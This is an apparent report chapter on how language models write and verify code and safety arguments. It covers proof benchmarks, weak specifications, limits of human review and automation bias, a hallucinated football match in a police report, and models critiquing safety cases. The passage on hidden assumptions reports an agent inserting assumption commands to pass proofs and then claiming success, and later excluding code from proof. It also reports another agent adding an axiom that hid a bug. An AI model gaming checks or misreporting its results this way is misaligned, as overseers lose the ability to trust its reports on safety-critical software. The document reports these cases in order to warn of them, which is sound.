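The more direct route is for the model to write in a language that has specifications and proofs built in. Early results were mixed. *Verifying LLM-Generated Code* (2025) had GPT-4o add SPARK annotations to existing programs, and it fully succeeded on 50.7% of them. In the same year, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine models thousands of specifications and asked for both code and proof:

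| Language | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Most of these tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code. Adding a description in ordinary English didn't significantly help the models.

Those scores are now out of date. On VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks, the nine models together solved about 25%. *Eureka* (2026) lists four agent systems that each prove at least 84.7% of VERINA, including one that proves all of it. The conditions weren't identical, but most of the gain seems to come from letting the model revise its proof after each error message. General-purpose models without such a loop still prove only 10.6 to 19.6%, even with 128 attempts per task. Similarly, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 with its reasoning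 switched off solved only 24.6% of a selection of the 2025 Lean tasks.

Agents also do well on proofs from existing verification projects. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), ordinary coding agents solved between 93 and 100 of 100 such tasks.

Whole programs are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested agents on 43 multi-module projects, asking them to write every function and prove every specification within 90 minutes. GPT-5.5 finished 27 projects. It proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but the researchers count only complete projects because the code may violate any specification left unproved. The proofs it couldn't finish mostly depended on properties shared across a project. The test didn't include the most recent models, which would presumably finish more.

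### Proofs about real software

In October 2026 Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). It also found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Nobody could review that much text, so the work is worthwhile only because a machine checks it.

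In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using Claude to verify xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code. The proof is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq and took 102 days. One theorem covers what appears on the screen when a user types certain commands, for every possible timing of eight processor cores and for power failures at any moment. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. Several depended on two processes acting at almost the same time, which makes them very hard to find by testing.

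The researchers guided the agents with instructions that added up to about three times the length of the paper. Several times, an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers had to throw its work away and state the goal more precisely.

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) used GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8 to write security software in SPARK, including encryption and a messaging client. The tools proved 49,280 statements about the code. He estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than verifying the code by hand, but the estimate is based on a single comparison between about six hours of supervision and six weeks for a junior developer.

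"Proved" means different things for different parts of the software. For most of it, Philipp's proofs show only that the code has no run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array. They show that the code computes the right answer for only a few components, such as the hash functions. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but makes a broader complaint in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things when they call software formally verified.

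AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, advertises GNAT Foundry, a product that combines AI code generation with SPARK proofs. AdaCore says in *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* that the product "proves every line". A buyer would need to know what it proves about each line. In a separate trial, an AdaCore engineer had an AI agent translate a C++ service into SPARK. The translation worked automatically, but the automatic proof got "not very far".

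### A proved brake that never brakes

Here is a brake function in Dafny. The line that begins with `ensures` is the specification, and `MaxForce` is the strongest braking the car allows:

```
method BrakeForce(timeToCollision: real) returns (force: real)
  ensures 0.0 <= force <= MaxForce
{
  force := 0.0;
}
```

Dafny will accept this function because its force never exceeds the maximum, whatever the input. But the force stays under the maximum only because the function never brakes, so a car that relied on it would be useless even though the proof is correct.

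An engineer who notices can add to the specification, but each addition leaves room for another bad program:

| Specification | Program that provably meets it | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| The force never exceeds the maximum | Always returns zero | The car never brakes |
| Also, the force is at its maximum when the time to collision is below one second | Always returns the maximum | The car never moves |
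| Also, the force is zero at one second or above | Compares the time with one second, as intended | The car brakes hard when the vehicle ahead pulls away |

The specification in the last row allows only one behaviour, and the code meets it exactly, but the requirement itself is wrong. When the vehicle ahead is pulling away, the closing speed is negative, and so is the time to collision. Any negative number is below one, so the program commands full braking even though the gap is widening.

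The 2025 benchmark also contained weak specifications, and the models wrote trivial programs when a specification allowed them. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications badly translated from another language. In roughly a quarter of the sample, then, the proof was valid but didn't establish the intended property.

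A program can have a property that sounds strong and still not do its job. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a compression program with a proof that decompressing a file always gives back the original. This property is essential, but a program that left every file unchanged would also have it.

The xv6 project had a similar problem with a much more complicated theorem. The theorem was supposed to show that files survive a crash, but it assumed that every reboot starts with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded in the design notes that this made the theorem empty. The notes were long, and the researchers learned of the problem only when they asked whether the work was finished. They have since proved a theorem that covers files across reboots.

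### Everything else that has to be true

Even with a good specification, a proof applies to the real car only if several other assumptions hold:

| Assumption | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The formal model means the same as the code | The model uses exact numbers, but the car's processor rounds them |
| The compiler is correct | The machine instructions differ from the code in the proof |
| The hardware works as described | A processor handles memory differently from its manual |
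| The code is fast enough | The right braking command comes after 300 milliseconds |
| The environment behaves as assumed | The radar reports a clear road when a pedestrian is crossing |
| The proof has no hidden assumptions | The model has told the checker to take a difficult step for granted |

Translation errors do happen in practice. Kaashoek and Zeldovich relied on a formal description of the RISC-V processor and found a bug in the tool that translates it into Lean. The original skips B in an expression such as "A and B" when A is false, but the translation always ran both. FORGE has about 9,000 lines of translation scripts that its developers haven't shown to preserve the meaning of the Java, so the trusted part of its process isn't small.

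**Compilers** don't have to be trusted if the proofs are about the compiled program, as the xv6 and Anthropic teams' proofs were. But any change to the source code changes the compiled program and breaks the proofs. For xv6, an agent repaired them within several hours each time. This is an advantage over testing, where a rewritten controller has to build up its record of failure-free runs from zero.

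Hardware descriptions can be wrong too, and the xv6 team found and reported a mistake in the official RISC-V one. But the description also revealed a bug that testing had missed, because people had run xv6 only on an emulator that turns on a certain memory feature by default. On a processor that follows the specification, the feature is off, and xv6 would have failed.

Timing usually needs separate evidence. The xv6 theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything. A frozen computer would satisfy it, so the researchers ran the system to confirm that it responds. In Vero, agents sometimes replaced an efficient algorithm with a slower one that was easier to prove correct. In a brake that must react within 100 milliseconds, the slower algorithm could respond too late.

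The model's behaviour matters again when it can add **hidden assumptions** to a proof. Philipp's agent couldn't prove part of an encryption program, so it inserted commands that made the tool assume the missing facts, then reported success. After he forbade this, it began excluding pieces of code from the proof, which is hard to ban because it is sometimes legitimate. An agent on the xv6 project added an axiom that hid a bug it hadn't noticed. Proof tools can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and a team should always check that list.

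### Turning claims into logic

Someone has to get from an English requirement to a formal specification, and a language model is an obvious candidate. Bloomfield tested this on 285 anonymised claims from real safety cases. Gemini Pro turned each claim into a simple logical statement with a subject, a verb and an object. It then turned the statement back into English, so that the result could be compared with the original:

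| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Small differences, same meaning | 148 | 52% |
| Meaning altered or lost | 36 | 13% |

The losses were mostly qualifiers. "Socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities", and one claim lost the clause "necessary to support safe operations". This is partly because a format of subject, verb and object leaves little room for conditions. Newer models and richer logics should do better, but safety requirements depend heavily on qualifiers. If "the brake acts on obstacles unless the driver is steering away" becomes "the brake acts on obstacles", the requirement now has the brake act even when the driver is steering away.

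Translating the logic back into English is a good way to find missing words, because a reader can see that they are gone, but it is much worse at revealing a wrong interpretation. The second translation starts from the logic, so a reader can use it to check the English against the logic, but not the logic against what the engineer meant. Bloomfield's example is the phrase "Threat assessment by system architecture", which has no verb, so the model has to supply one. If it chose "is adequate" when the engineer meant "is performed", the English version would repeat "is adequate", and nothing in the original phrase would contradict it.

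A single word can cause the same problem. Suppose the model translates "brake for any obstacle" into a rule about things called `Obstacle`, but defines `Obstacle` elsewhere as a detected vehicle. The rule translates back to "brake for any obstacle", which matches the original exactly, even though the car would not brake for pedestrians.

Bloomfield's three categories come from comparing the original claims with the back-translations, so they can't include errors of this kind. The true number of altered claims may well be higher than 36.

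Yan and colleagues' templates avoid part of the problem because the engineer chooses the interpretation when she rewrites the requirement. The rest of the translation follows fixed rules that a team can test once and reuse. The engineer can still choose the wrong interpretation, but at least a person who knows the system makes the choice.

### Proof as evidence under aviation rules

Aviation has accepted proof as evidence since 2011, when DO-178C came out with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. A team can use proofs in place of some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never accepts a false statement as proved, and the team must justify every assumption. The team must still run some tests on the real hardware.

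A model's proof can count as much as an engineer's, because none of this depends on who wrote it. Wei and colleagues consider the results of all three of their tools to be forms of evidence that the standards recognise. They also list what else certification requires, including validated requirements, independent checks and tool qualification. A team that drops tests because a proof succeeded has to qualify the proof tool, which for FORGE would include the translation scripts. For now, Wei and colleagues say an engineer should review FORGE's output before trusting it as evidence.

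Independence is a particular concern when the model writes both the code and the specification. If it misreads "obstacle" as "vehicle" in both, the proof will succeed but show only that the code matches the specification.

Goal 2 in the brake's safety case is that the software demands full braking within 100 milliseconds when the time to collision falls below one second. A proof could support part of this goal by showing that the software always issues the command in that situation. The team would need separate evidence that the software meets the 100-millisecond limit, and would have to state the other assumptions in the argument, where an assessor can question them.

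### Checking the specification

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the evidence supports their claim. Different ways of checking a specification find different problems.

**Mutation** finds specifications that are too weak. An engineer breaks a program that meets the specification, for example by replacing `MaxForce` with zero or reversing a comparison, and tries to prove that it still meets the specification. If the proof succeeds, the specification doesn't rule out that fault. The first brake specification would fail this test immediately. A failed proof is less informative, because the solver may have failed to prove a true statement. Language models help because an agent can try hard to prove each broken version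 at little cost.

Mutation testing can't show that a specification requires the wrong behavior. In the third brake example, the proof fails for any program that correctly keeps the brake off when the vehicle ahead pulls away, so the mistaken specification looks strict.

Proofs can reveal contradictions in specifications. Vero's agents may submit a proof that no program could satisfy a given specification, or that two specifications conflict. This exposed several errors that manual review had missed. But as Ye and colleagues point out, a proof can't show that a specification is complete or has the right meaning.

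Tests check the specification against the real world. SPARK specifications can run as part of the program, so a team can feed in recorded traffic and check whether the specification matches what a good driver would have done. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* recommends such tests for checking the assumptions behind a proof. *AxDafny* (2026) converts proved programs into Python and runs them against the tests that came with the original programming problems.

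Tests exposed the errors in Philipp's two best examples of wrong code with valid proofs. In one, the agent swapped two fields when calculating an encryption key for SSH, a protocol for secure connections. No specification covered the order of the fields, so every proof succeeded. When he connected the program to OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, the initial handshake worked but the first encrypted message failed. In the other, an encoder always used two bits per number, which is right only for the smallest version of the algorithm. It passed the official tests for that version and failed those for the larger ones.

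People have to decide whether the specification is what they want. Proof reduces how much they must read, but what remains can still be long. The definitions behind the xv6 screen theorem run to 4,627 lines, plus about 21,000 lines describing the processor, compared with 1.6 million lines of proof. The brake specification is only three lines long, but an engineer could easily approve it without considering a car that is pulling away.

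## Human review of generated work

Even when generated work comes with a proof, people have to read the specification. Most generated work has no proof, so someone has to read the code, hazard table or licensing chapter and find the mistakes. Whether that works depends on how much there is to read and how many of the mistakes people notice.

### How long the reading takes

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the best-documented example of how fast language models can now write code. Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript. It isn't safety-critical, since a programmer whose copy crashes usually loses only some time. In May 2026, Sumner used a pre-release Claude model to translate Bun's roughly 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which took 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak.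 Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

He didn't read all of it. He relied mainly on tests with more than a million individual checks and on other copies of Claude that reviewed every line. He also compared "a lot of the code" with the Zig original himself.

We need a reading speed to estimate how long a full human review would have taken. An article in CM Crossroads, based on a vendor's book about code review, advises reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. In the vendor's data, reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects than average, while those who read more than 450 lines an hour found fewer than average in 87% of cases.

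The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The Rust version has 780,000 lines, its approximate size in July. The change that Sumner merged in May added just over a million, so this is on the low side.
- One person reads each line once, at 400 lines an hour. The second column below uses half that speed, which may be more realistic for safety-critical code.
- A reviewer can do four hours of careful reading a day. This figure is a guess.
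- Discussing problems, fixing them and reading the fixes takes no time.

| | 400 lines an hour | 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of reading | 1,950 | 3,900 |
| Working days for one reviewer | 488 | 975 |
| Reviewers needed to finish in 11 days | 45 | 89 |

One engineer supervised the writing, but reading everything in the same time would have taken at least 45 people. Keeping up with Claude's peak speed would have taken 195 people reading at once.

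Many safety-critical functions are small enough that reviewers have time to read all the code. The underwater vehicle's controller in the FORGE experiments had 613 lines, which one person could read in about an hour and a half. Reviewers run short of time when a company generates the software for a whole vehicle. They also run short when it regenerates a controller instead of editing it, because someone then has to reread the whole program after every change.

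Generated code may also take longer to review than the same amount of human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and reports that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people. This could mean that the code had more problems or that the reviewers were more careful with it.

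### How many faults people miss

Reviewers can read every line and still miss faults. Boehm and Basili's often-quoted figure is that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) reports that, in data from training courses, developers who reviewed their own designs caught 53% of the defects they had made in the design phase. Both figures predate language models.

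Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people check a coding agent's work. Their 36 participants all knew some Python, and each used the agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

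The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. If safety engineers are similar, a reviewer's signature on generated code is weak evidence that the code is correct.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only seven people were in the advanced group. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. They spent 62% of their time without typing when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it, presumably because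 they were reading and thinking more. The number of comments or clicks a reviewer makes would be a poor way for a company to judge their work.

The tasks were short, nobody's safety depended on them, and participants reviewed only the agent's code. The experiment therefore can't show whether people miss more mistakes in a model's code than in a colleague's.

The number of faults left after a review is

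remaining faults = thousands of lines × faults per thousand lines × share missed

CM Crossroads expects at least 50 defects per thousand lines of new code and perhaps 20 to 30 in mature code, and warns that such rules break down easily. For a brake controller of 1,000 lines, this gives:

| Faults before review | Left if reviewers miss 40% | Left if reviewers miss 61% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (new code) | 20 | 30 |
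| 25 (mature code) | 10 | 15 |
| 5 (assumed, after thorough testing) | 2 | 3 |

Most of these faults would be minor, and the first two rows describe code written by people. The 61% comes from defects that the researchers had designed to get past the tests, so it is probably too high for ordinary faults. Still, the formula shows what a company would need to know before replacing its programmers with a model. Suppose the model makes 30 faults per thousand lines where the programmers made 50, but its faults are harder to spot, so reviewers miss 70% instead of 40%. Then 21 faults per thousand lines remain instead of 20, so the product is slightly worse even though the model made fewer faults. If the company also uses the model to write ten times as much code, it will have about ten times as many remaining faults.

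Bun did much better than the table would suggest. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke because of it), or about one per 41,000 lines. That is impressive, but it is weak evidence of how well a new program would turn out, because Bun already had an extensive test suite and a working original to compare with, and few new safety functions have either. The count also includes only regressions found by July.

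### Longer looks and automation bias

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) compared how people review the same code with and without an AI label. The researchers asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each part had the label for some participants and not for others.

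Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex parts. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers take as a sign that they read no more closely. Many had said in interviews that they reviewed AI-generated code more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the files but deliberately didn't measure how many the participants found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped them find more.

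Participants also disagreed about what to look for. One test manager expected fewer logical errors from AI than from people and reported paying the labelled code little attention, although the eye tracker recorded more time on it. A developer expected AI code to pass the tests but still contain logical errors. A company that lets each reviewer decide what to look for will get very different reviews.

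Automation bias could make reviewers miss even errors that they have the knowledge to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in medical diagnosis and other fields. It also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took more effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. A safety engineer who finds an incorrect unsafe control action in an analysis may have to change the requirements and tests that depend on it, so she has a similar reason to leave the error uncorrected.

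However, many of these experiments use people who have little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks like those in their jobs, and all four studies that found no automation bias were of this kind. This is good news for safety engineering, where the reviewers are experts and take responsibility for the result. But experts can also miss errors for other reasons, and even a fully alert one can fail to notice that a hazard table lacks a row.

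A model's comments can also steer experts towards minor problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received code reviews written by a language model. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

No controlled experiment seems to have measured how many errors safety engineers catch when they revise a hazard analysis or safety argument that a model drafted. The NASA review called for this kind of evidence in 2025. In Qi and colleagues' STPA study, experts revised ChatGPT's answers, but there was no comparison group. Zafar and colleagues propose validation practices and training for engineers who use language models, and acknowledge that these measures still need testing. The experiments with programmers are the closest substitute, but they may make reviewing safety documents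 look easier than it is. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants could look for a defect by running the code with their own inputs, which isn't possible with a hazard table.

### Why supervising is different from doing

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about supervising machines in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses the operators of industrial plants. Engineers automate the routine work and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But the operator got her skill and her feel for the plant from doing the routine work. After automation she gets less practice, yet she may need more skill than before because she has to step in when the situation is unusual and difficult.

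An engineer who reviews generated code is in much the same position. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". The first engineers to review generated brake software will have years of experience writing it by hand, but their successors may have very little. Researchers can't detect that difference by studying only today's reviewers.

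Errors in generated work are also harder to see because the text around them is fluent. One of the regressions in Bun came from a line that looked almost identical in Zig and Rust. It checked that a function had returned the right value. Zig calls the function in every version of the program, but the Rust compiler removes the whole check, including the call, from the version released to users. As a result, the developers' own version worked, but the released one stopped refreshing some web pages correctly. A reviewer comparing the two files would have had to remember this difference between the languages to notice the error.

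Reviewers can also become less careful when errors are rare. Suppose an engineer reviews 20 functions a day. If one function in 20 has a serious fault, she encounters about one a day. If a better model makes only one such fault in 1,000 functions, she encounters one about every ten weeks, and in between she learns to treat reviewing as a formality. Reading less carefully is a sensible way to save time when mistakes do little harm, but in brake software the one remaining fault could kill somebody.

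There is some evidence that people relax quickly after seeing a failure. Participants in the experiment fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall participants did no better after a visible failure than before one, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But if the effect is real, catching a mistake will do little to keep a reviewer attentive for long.

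Reviewers also know what kinds of mistakes their colleagues make. One game developer in the eye-tracking study said that if a person had written strangely complicated code, he would assume there was a reason for it, but in an AI-written function it would just seem strange. That assumption is often right about a colleague's code, and the reviewer can ask her about it. She can also tell him which parts she was unsure about, so that he can start there. A reviewer of generated code has to find the difficult parts himself, without having tried and rejected any alternatives. As with the safety arguments, he lacks much of the understanding that comes from producing the work.

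### The football match that never happened

In at least one documented case, false information generated by AI got into the evidence for an official safety decision. The English football club Aston Villa was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The city's safety advisory group, which advises the council on safety at sports grounds, was briefed by West Midlands Police and on 16 October advised Aston Villa to allow no away fans. After public criticism, the group's chair asked the police for written evidence so that the group could reconsider on 24 October.

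The police report stated that Maccabi's most recent UK match was against West Ham in November 2023, but no such match took place. Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, investigated the report in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). One interviewee told him that the match came from a Microsoft Copilot search. The chief constable at the time had told both Cooke and MPs that the force hadn't used AI. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the chief constable later acknowledged in a letter to MPs that Copilot had hallucinated the match.

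Anyone could have found the mistake within minutes by checking West Ham's fixtures. A senior officer wrote the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it. But the commander responsible for intelligence wasn't involved, and some of the material hadn't gone through the force's intelligence staff, whose job was to validate it. The Home Affairs Committee concluded in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that the police "failed to do even basic due diligence". The committee had also seen confidential evidence that some key claims about earlier disorder in Amsterdam came from Copilot.

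The group made its original decision eight days before it considered the report, so the invented match doesn't explain that decision. In August 2026, the police watchdog, the IOPC, was still investigating five people's conduct and had not yet decided whether any of them had a case to answer. One allegation is that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings.

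Safety engineers should recognise the circumstances in which the police wrote this report, although the police weren't safety engineers and a police report is less technical than a safety case. The police were writing up the evidence for a decision that had already been made, and Cooke found that confirmation bias had affected their assessment. Companies also often write a safety argument after they have settled on the design. Once the Copilot text was in the report, nothing distinguished it from the rest, so a later reader had no reason to check it first.

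### People make mistakes too

Human work has always contained errors, and review has never caught them all. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) starts from a statement by the programmer Robert C. Martin, who wrote in July 2026 that he no longer read any of his agents' code and relied on tests and other checks instead. Martin has since backed away from some of this. Seemann came to see that reading code had never been a foolproof way to know whether it was correct, though he had first asked how anyone could know without reading it. He thinks a process run by language models only has to be better than the human one. He sees no inherent barrier to that, but doesn't claim it has happened yet.

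That is the right standard, and it means that containing errors is not enough reason to reject generated work. It is also a demanding standard, because the comparison has to include the reviewers. A company needs to know how many faults remain after review in both processes, and it can't work that out from the model's error rate alone, as the calculation above shows. Nobody seems to have published that comparison for safety-critical software.

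Data from ordinary programming suggests that human involvement still helps. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41% of cases. A security scanner flagged vulnerabilities in this code at about 3.8 times the rate for code written by people alone, and 3.2 times the rate for code that people and agents wrote together. The rate for the shared code was therefore only about 1.2 times the rate for purely human code. However, the work developers hand over completely may differ from the work they share with agents, which could explain part of the difference.

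Seemann also asks who is liable. A court can punish the person who approved the release, but not the model. Someone has to sign off on a safety-critical project, and it's hard to see what an engineer is vouching for if she signs for 780,000 lines she had no time to read.

### Making review more effective

One remedy is to plant errors and see whether reviewers find them, which also helps estimate how many real errors they miss. If a team plants *S* errors and the reviewers find *s* of them along with *n* real ones, the total number of real errors is roughly *nS*/*s*. For example, if they find six of ten planted errors and 12 real ones, there were probably about 20 real errors, of which about eight remain. The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange when a model's most dangerous mistakes are the ones nobody expects.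 The team should plant the errors in a copy of the work so that a forgotten one doesn't end up in the finished system.

Planted errors might keep reviewers alert as well. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the increase. If the effect of a visible failure fades after one correct task, a team would have to plant errors often and tell reviewers soon afterwards which ones they had missed.

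Another remedy is to attach a source to every factual claim. A link makes checking quicker, which should help if people skip checks because of the effort. Requiring a source would probably have exposed the West Ham match, because there was no real match to link to. For code, the equivalent is a link to the requirement. In the eye-tracking study, the AI label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt in their review. Some went back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched. This helps reviewers find code that departs from the request, but not mistakes in the request itself. Source links can also create false confidence, as when the model cited a table for the Farley plant's design pressure and the table didn't contain the number.

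Smaller units are easier to review. In the data behind the CM Crossroads article, reviewers found far fewer defects per line once there were more than 200 lines to inspect, though larger changes may have contained fewer defects per line to begin with. Tetteh and colleagues' hazard analysis tool applies this idea by stopping after each major section and prompting the engineer for what to add, remove or explain in more detail. It also lists areas where it may have missed hazards and requests more scenarios. They don't report whether engineers find more errors this way, and a busy engineer could still click through the questions without checking the analysis carefully. Splitting up the work doesn't shorten it either, since Bun would still need 1,950 sessions of 400 lines each. It can also hide faults in how the parts fit together, where some practitioners in the eye-tracking study expected AI-written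 code to go wrong.

The remedy with the best rationale is for engineers to do their own work before looking at the model's, as Siddique advises for hazard analysis. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) also argues for having a person and an AI system check in parallel. In one of its examples, the person finds 80% of the hazards and the AI finds 60%, so together they miss only 8%. Like the formula for combined recall, this assumes that their misses are independent. Designers of AI tools use the term "cognitive forcing" for a related idea, making people think about a problem before or while they get the machine's help. Nobody seems to have tested it on safety engineers.

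An engineer can easily do her own hazard analysis before reading a generated one, but writing her own program first would defeat the purpose of generating the code. She could instead spend a quarter of an hour listing the situations in which the brake must act and those in which it must stay off before she opens the generated code. If her list includes a vehicle ahead that is pulling away, she will look for that case in the code, but she may never think of it if she reads the code first.

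Finally, a team can focus its review on the code where a mistake would do the most harm. If 1% of a program of Bun's size were safety-critical, one person reading 200 lines an hour could review that part in 39 hours, or about two working weeks at four hours a day. Having two people read it independently would take about four weeks of reviewing time in total. The standards already require more checking at higher integrity levels. But this approach depends on the hazard analysis used to identify the critical code, so if a model makes a mistake in that analysis, the reviewers could miss the code that most needs review. The team also has to make sure that the other 99% can't interfere with the critical part, for instance by overwriting its memory or using the processor when the brake needs it.

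## Models that check other models' work

Reading all of Bun in 11 days would have taken 45 people, so Sumner had other copies of Claude review every line. A second model is fast and cheap, and boredom doesn't affect its reviews. Whether it can replace a human reviewer depends on how many faults it finds and whether it misses the same faults as the model that did the work.

### Models as critics of safety arguments

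Several experiments have tested how well models find defeaters. Some use Eliminative Argumentation, a notation that classifies defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason why a claim may be false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason why even sound evidence may not establish the claim. For the emergency brake, examples are, respectively, "unless the radar misses pedestrians", "but the timer was badly calibrated" and "unless the brake behaves differently on a wet road than on the test track".

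*CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time and asked it to list every defeater, as an expert safety analyst would. The model got no examples or information about the system. Most of the claims came from a published argument, with 61 claims and 103 known defeaters, about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. The rest came from an argument, with six claims and 20 defeaters, that a drone has enough battery charge for its mission.

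Two of the researchers rated how well the model's answers matched the known defeaters, and their ratings agreed closely. In both arguments, more than half of the known defeaters had a complete match, more than a third had a partial match, and fewer than 15% had no match.

This is a good result for such an old model, but the match rates measure only recall. A model that lists enough doubts about each claim will match many of the experts' doubts, and the rates don't count the useless ones. GPT-3.5 may also have seen the collider argument in training.

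Many of the defeaters that GPT-3.5 missed were doubts about something the claim took for granted. One claim was that the system would cut off the beam after losing a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one nearby could be mistaken for it, but GPT-3.5 didn't. It did find five plausible new doubts about the drone, including that birds might attack it and force it to keep dodging. It also produced far-fetched ones, such as budget constraints.

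Khakzad Shahandashti, Sivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, asked GPT-4 Turbo 22 questions about Eliminative Argumentation. Two experts rated the answers 1.40 on average, on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). Despite the title, the questions mostly tested knowledge of the notation. Seven asked for examples, such as a claim and a defeater for it, but a model that invents both hasn't found a weakness in a real system. The NASA review's objection to knowledge checks also applies to this study.

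*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports a more realistic test, in which eight practitioners used a model while developing safety arguments. They added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their arguments and found the tool especially useful as a sanity check after a first pass. About 30% of the defeaters in the study came only from the model and about 23% only from the people. In a separate assessment of 171 generated defeaters, three reviewers found that about half were specific about what was wrong, where and why, and that only about 5% were beyond repair.

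### Reviewing a whole argument

In *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed four complete GSN arguments, including the one for Baidu Apollo. The models applied four criteria from the GSN standard: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether it conforms to the notation's rules, whether it is complete and unambiguous, and whether it withstands criticism. With three kinds of prompt and five runs of each, they produced 960 reviews.

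The models gave the arguments average scores between 2.5 and 3.75, where 1 is perfect and 5 is totally flawed. Despite these similar averages, their agreement on individual arguments was about what chance would produce, and often slightly worse. A team that got a 2 from one model would have learned very little, because another model might well have given the same argument a 4.

One of the researchers rated all 960 reviews, using guidelines agreed with a colleague, because there was no list of the arguments' real flaws to compare them with. The best combination of model and prompt was DeepSeek-R1 with step-by-step instructions and a worked example, which averaged 1.95 across informativeness, coherence and usefulness, again with 1 as the best score. GPT-4o with a plain prompt averaged 3.59.

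Two of the arguments had known mechanical faults, which were duplicate labels and unsupported goals. The models usually found at least half of the duplicates but missed some of the unsupported goals. An infusion pump argument had two goals labelled G3, and only one lacked support, but Gemini reported that both did. A short conventional program could find all the faults of both kinds without mistakes. A reviewing model would be more useful if it could find faults such as Apollo's one-millimetre requirement, but the ratings don't show whether any of the four models could.

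### What a flood of doubts costs

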